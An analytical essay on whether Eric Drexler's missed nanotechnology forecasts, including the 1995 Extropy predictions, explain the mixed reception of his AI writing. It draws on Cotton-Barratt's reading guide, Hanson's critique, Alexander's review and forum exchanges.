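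Some sympathetic readers have a reason to ignore Drexler's poor reputation among scientists. In a forum discussion of why his nanotechnology had faded from view, one participant quoted a review of *Where's My Flying Car?*, a book by the nanotechnology advocate J. Storrs Hall. According to the review, materials scientists took over the word "nanotechnology" and damaged the original idea's reputation to win federal grants. The review also cites a finding that economic growth correlated positively with private research spending (0.26) and negatively with public spending (−0.37). These correlations cannot show what happened in one field, and the review dates the federal programme ten years too early. Still, readers who accept this story will hold the rejection against the scientists rather than Drexler.

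### The forecasts of 1995

The fifteenth issue of *Extropy* carried an article called "Future Forecasts" by Drexler, Miller, the magazine's editor Max More, the computer scientist Nick Szabo, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the futurist FM-2030 and Stephen Bridge, who worked in cryonics. According to Tabarrok, the seven gave their best estimates of when people would have things like indefinite lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters". Tabarrok checked the accuracy of the forecasts in 2023.

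A critic of Drexler later cited a comparison of the seven in which he came last. According to the critic, Drexler had expected four developments by 2026, none of which has happened: complete molecular assemblers, the revival of patients frozen by cryonics organisations, the copying of human minds into computers, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

The last forecast is so extreme that the critic may have misreported it. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. A ship that left in 2015 at half the speed of light would have arrived in about 2023, and a message sent back on arrival would still be on its way. A forecast of an economy elsewhere in the solar system by 2026 would also have been extreme, but possible.

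Drexler made fewer separate mistakes than the list suggests. In *Engines*, he expected molecular machines to repair the cells of frozen patients and make spacecraft and computers enormously better. Because he got the assembler's date wrong, most of his other dates were likely to be wrong too.

Coming last is also weak evidence that Drexler was a poor forecaster. When seven people predict dates for something that still has not happened, the one with the earliest date does worst, so his place shows mainly that he was the most optimistic of seven optimistic forecasters. Even if all seven had been equally good, each would have had a one in seven chance of coming last. The size of his misses is stronger evidence. He had studied the assembler longer than any of the others and still expected it decades too soon.

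He made a similar mistake in *Wired* in 1993. Elon University's archive of old predictions quotes him as expecting "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to the size of molecules and a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. In 2015 the switching part of a transistor in the best chips was about 20 nanometres long, nearly a hundred atoms, and a good phone roughly matched one of the fastest supercomputers of 1993. Drexler was right about the direction but overestimated the result by a factor of several hundred thousand.

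Governments were optimistic too. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by someone who studied nanotechnology at university, cites President Clinton's promise of molecular computers the size of a teardrop and as powerful as the fastest supercomputers. In 2002 an American federal agency expected the nanotechnology market to exceed $1 trillion by 2015. Drexler's dates were still inaccurate, but these forecasts make them look less eccentric for their time.

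### The exchange under Cotton-Barratt's guide

The critic raised these forecasts in a comment on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by Owen Cotton-Barratt that does not mention nanotechnology. Cotton-Barratt wrote it because people to whom he recommended the essays often did not know what to do with them. He had been reading Drexler on AI for more than ten years, and many other accounts of the future now felt hollow to him, as science fiction had come to feel once he understood how economies work.

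The critic granted that Drexler had been a good influence on scientists, but asked why anyone should be interested in predictions from someone with such a poor record. One reader replied that Drexler had almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies would arrive, and that people should read him to imagine what is possible. The reader was nearly right about the predictions. In 2016 Drexler estimated how many years a molecular printer would take if someone funded the work, so the forecast can't be tested until someone does. In his recent essays he is more likely to give the order of events than their dates.

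Cotton-Barratt answered that he was not asking anyone to defer to Drexler. He said that if everything on the list came true in the next 30 years, Drexler would have been wrong by a factor of two, which Cotton-Barratt would count as mostly a win. He thought this was quite plausible, and more likely within 60 years. The critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of the forecasts came true in the next 30 years.

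An error of a factor of two matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to work on, though it may not matter much to a historian of technology. A chemist who chose a career in 1995 because assemblers were thought to be 30 years away would be close to retirement by now. This defence could also be repeated indefinitely, since somebody could ask for another 30 years in 2056.

The critic then argued, more convincingly, that readers in these circles still gave Drexler unusual authority even though his very persuasive picture of the future had turned out badly wrong. Hundreds of other people write about AI, the critic added, and many of them know more about it and have no such failures behind them. "Badly wrong" is too strong, because a nanofactory may still be possible despite the missed dates. But those dates show that a detailed and consistent picture can convince intelligent readers that something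 is close when it isn't, and readers of the AI essays face the same risk.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that the counterarguments were worth making, but said he had found Drexler's AI writing singularly helpful to his own thinking. Another reader had just recommended it to someone who was trying to control AI by dividing up its tasks. That reader said Drexler's essay on why AI systems don't want anything had changed their view of existential risk from AI more than any other argument since the release of ChatGPT. These sincere reports of usefulness are not evidence that the essays are right, but they show that Drexler's old forecasts had not put everyone off.

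### Hanson on speed and on having enough

Robin Hanson wrote *My Critique Of Drexler* in 2013, before Drexler had published any of his AI reports. It is the best-informed case for trusting Drexler on physics and doubting him on other subjects. Hanson agreed with most of what Drexler expected full nanotechnology to do for manufacturing. He accepted, for example, that the cost of making one more unit of most goods would fall close to the cost of the energy, cooling and raw materials used.

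Hanson supported his doubts about timing by noting that growth could continue at its present rate for several hundred years before it reached the limits Drexler had described, or slow down tenfold and continue for thousands. He wrote that Drexler had mapped a wide landscape that people still had to cross on foot, but that much of *Radical Abundance* reads as though a helicopter would carry them over it. He accepted that full nanotechnology could do many things quickly once it existed, but argued that a jet's ability to circle the world in a day never meant that the first country with any industry could take over the world.

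One of Hanson's readers replied that such estimates were reasonable if human minds did all the work, but that machine intelligence could speed it up. Drexler now relies on the same point, which weakens Hanson's objection but does not remove it, because Drexler still has to explain how AI would shorten slow laboratory work.

Hanson's other criticism applies almost unchanged to the AI essays. He complained that Drexler improvised his own social science and seemed unaware that experts had already studied the questions. Hanson wrote that most economists had long since given up the idea that people stop wanting more once they have "enough". He argued that people and countries with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still be relatively poor and would struggle to catch up. Drexler's case for cooperation over AI depends on much the same view of what people want, although he now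 frames it as diminishing returns. Hanson's complaint about expertise is weaker now, since Drexler's recent essays draw on political scientists such as Robert Jervis.

### How much of this applies to his AI work

The missed dates matter most where Drexler's argument depends on speed, as in his plan for cooperation between rival powers. A reader who remembers 1995 has good reason to be wary of how quickly he expects abundance to arrive. The dates have almost no bearing on whether a machine translator needs goals of its own, or whether people can split a design project into bounded tasks. The chemistry that Richard Smalley disputed is irrelevant to both questions.

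Another reason for discounting Drexler's AI work, his association with grey goo, depends on the mistaken belief that the work gives a similar warning. In another forum thread, a participant listed him among people who had raised alarms about earlier technologies, and treated his view of AI as the same as Yudkowsky's. Another reader objected that Drexler was more moderate and more interesting than that, and that many section titles in his 2019 report dispute claims Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made. This reader accepted the general point about failed alarms but thought it was unfair to Drexler.

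Readers can also judge Drexler more directly by his 2019 forecasts, which are now more than seven years old. In one discussion of them, participants credited him with expecting millions of AI systems where others expected one, and with expecting developers to keep using deep learning. One participant warned against judging any forecaster by a list of hits and misses, and wanted a comparison with other people or with simple rules. For example, anyone who assumed that nothing would change would also have been right about deep learning. The 1995 survey allows a comparison with other people because seven people answered the same questions, but those questions were about other technologies.

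### Reviews that leave nanotechnology out

Readers who wrote about Drexler's AI work mostly did not mention his past, which suggests that it did not strongly influence how they received the work.

| Review or discussion | What it assesses | Does it raise nanotechnology? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | The 2019 report | No | Alexander introduces Drexler as a researcher who works alongside Bostrom |
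| *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* | The later essays | No | Cotton-Barratt recommends them despite the style |
| Comments under that guide | The later essays | Yes, through the 1995 forecasts | One reader argues against giving Drexler special attention, and others defend him |
| Forum comments on a recent overview essay | The essay | No | Readers attack the prose |
| Forum thread on past alarms | His view of AI, in passing | Yes | One participant treats him as another Yudkowsky, and a second corrects this |
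| *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* | His nanotechnology only | Yes | The essay sides with Smalley and leaves out his AI work |

Alexander's silence about nanotechnology is the most informative. He raised several objections and reported others from people to whom he had shown the review, but none concerned nanotechnology. The credential he mentioned was Drexler's affiliation with the institute. To a reader new to the subject, Drexler's credibility came from Bostrom's reputation as much as his own.

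The reviewers' silence comes from a biased sample, though, because anyone who had already dismissed Drexler was unlikely to review him. One such reader commented in 2012 on *Disappointment in the Future*, a post by MinibearRex (2012). The reader, a cryonics supporter who had waited decades for molecular nanotechnology, no longer found Drexler's ideas at all credible and wanted the cryonics movement to drop them quietly because they had damaged its reputation. Mainstream scientists had thought that cryonics damaged the reputation of Drexler's ideas instead. The reader also believed that Drexler expected the parts of his machines to assemble themselves, as biological molecules do in water, but his factory design does not work that way. Someone with these views in 2012 was unlikely to open an AI report by Drexler three years later, so their opinion would be missing from its reviews.

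The last essay in the table suggests that the audiences for Drexler's nanotechnology and AI work seldom overlap. Its writer chose to study nanotechnology in India in the early 2010s, began on Drexler's side and slowly came to accept that Smalley had a point. The writer then argues that the industry sells AI as a "digital polymath" with plans and intentions, a picture that could fail even if the technology succeeds. Drexler has made a similar complaint for years, that people imagine AI as a kind of person, but the essay does not mention it, even though the writer knew his nanotechnology work well.

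### Dense prose and unanswered questions

Even Drexler's friends find him hard to read. Alexander thought the 2019 report less readable than *Superintelligence*. Cotton-Barratt warns that the later essays are abstract and dense, often challenge readers' existing concepts, and avoid some questions. He advises against reading them slowly, sentence by sentence, because a passage may make no sense until the reader has seen the whole argument. He used to hope that other people would write simpler versions, but he has lost faith in that and now thinks readers have to work out the ideas for themselves, which is a lot to ask of someone not yet convinced that the ideas are worth the effort.

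Drexler had trouble reaching readers before his AI work. A member of a Minnesota futurists' club told The Rake (2007) about giving friends seventeen copies of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's book for general readers, for Christmas. "I don't think anyone read it all the way through," the member said, and the friends had compared it to science fiction.

A recent essay meant to show how his ideas fit together made matters worse. Drexler said in the essay that he had asked Claude to find and summarise the core of his newsletter series, then steered the revisions and edited the result. Several forum readers found the essay vague and nearly unreadable, and one suspected that AI had written much of it. Cotton-Barratt had got some value from it, but he took these reactions as strong evidence that newcomers should not start with it and changed his guide slightly.

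One forum reader called Drexler's statement that optimisation means minimising the use of resources plainly false, since a salesman may want to sell as many goods as possible. The reader is right about the sentence, but Drexler's 2019 argument covered only systems that developers penalise for using time and memory, and the summary left out that condition. In *When Ideas Round to False*, he blamed other people for dropping such conditions from his ideas about nanotechnology.

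Drexler's omissions also put off some readers. Cotton-Barratt lists several questions he says little about, including when people would want agents anyway, how far a few companies will dominate and which effects of AI will come first. A participant in the original discussion of the 2019 report complained that Drexler had ignored such questions even when asked. Cotton-Barratt guessed that Drexler thinks others are better placed to answer, or finds the questions a distraction from his main message. Either may be true, but readers who get no answer may reasonably suspect that there isn't a good one.

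### Where he published, what he argued and when

Drexler published his AI work as institute reports and newsletter articles. Journal reviewers would probably have made him cut the repetition and answer objections. Publishing outside journals could have lost him readers in economics and political science, where journals matter a good deal. It doesn't explain his reception among people who worry about AI risk very well, because much of their debate takes place on forums and *Superintelligence* was not a journal article either. The form of the 2019 report may have hurt it more. Alexander observed that by then the field had moved from arguments aimed at the public towards technical papers full of mathematics, and the report was a 200-page prose outline that fit neither category.

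Drexler's thesis was probably a bigger obstacle than his reputation. Many of his readers had spent years trying to work out how to give a single powerful agent safe goals, and he was telling them that nobody needed to build one. The people to whom Alexander showed his review still sided with Bostrom, and they could have done so without knowing about Drexler's dispute with Smalley.

Reactions to similar earlier arguments provide a rough test of whether Drexler's name made the difference. When Alexander asked his readers whether anyone had made these arguments before, many mentioned Hanson, who had long expected many AI systems when others expected one. Others mentioned an older debate about AI as a tool. Alexander concluded that the two together were more or less Drexler's thesis "minus some polish". He had read some of those discussions but thought he had failed to understand them. The ideas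 had therefore made little impression on at least one attentive reader when they came from people with no record in nanotechnology. This is a single case, and Hanson has his own reputation for unusual opinions, but it counts against the idea that Drexler's past was the main problem. The readers' answers also suggest that some people may have found the report unoriginal.

Language models arrived too late to explain the early reaction. GPT-2 came out soon after the report, but Drexler's remark about a mixed reception dates from a conversation a few years before Alexander's August 2019 review. Alexander used Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo as examples, and did not raise language models as an objection. Language models have had more influence on how people have read the report since. Critics who now fault Drexler for expecting specialised systems are judging his AI work on its own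 record.

### How far reputation explains the reception

Drexler's nanotechnology work almost certainly brought him to Oxford, and without the post there his AI work would probably have had a much smaller audience. His reputation may also have helped him at OpenAI and DeepMind, but this is a guess. It certainly lost him some goodwill, as the critic who commented under Cotton-Barratt's guide said directly. It probably also put off other readers who never wrote about it, and nobody can estimate their number from published reviews.

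Drexler's reputation seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the mixed reception. His readers gave other reasons for resisting him, which were good enough to explain most of what they wrote. A survey of AI researchers who had heard of the 2019 report but chose not to read it could change that judgement, because they are the most likely to have been put off by his reputation.

Drexler's difficult prose and weak forecasting record probably also made each other more damaging. Readers can judge an argument by working through it or by looking at the author's record, and fewer would have needed his record if he had written more clearly. Working through one of his essays may take several readings, according to Cotton-Barratt, while reading the list of forecasts from 1995 takes less than a minute.
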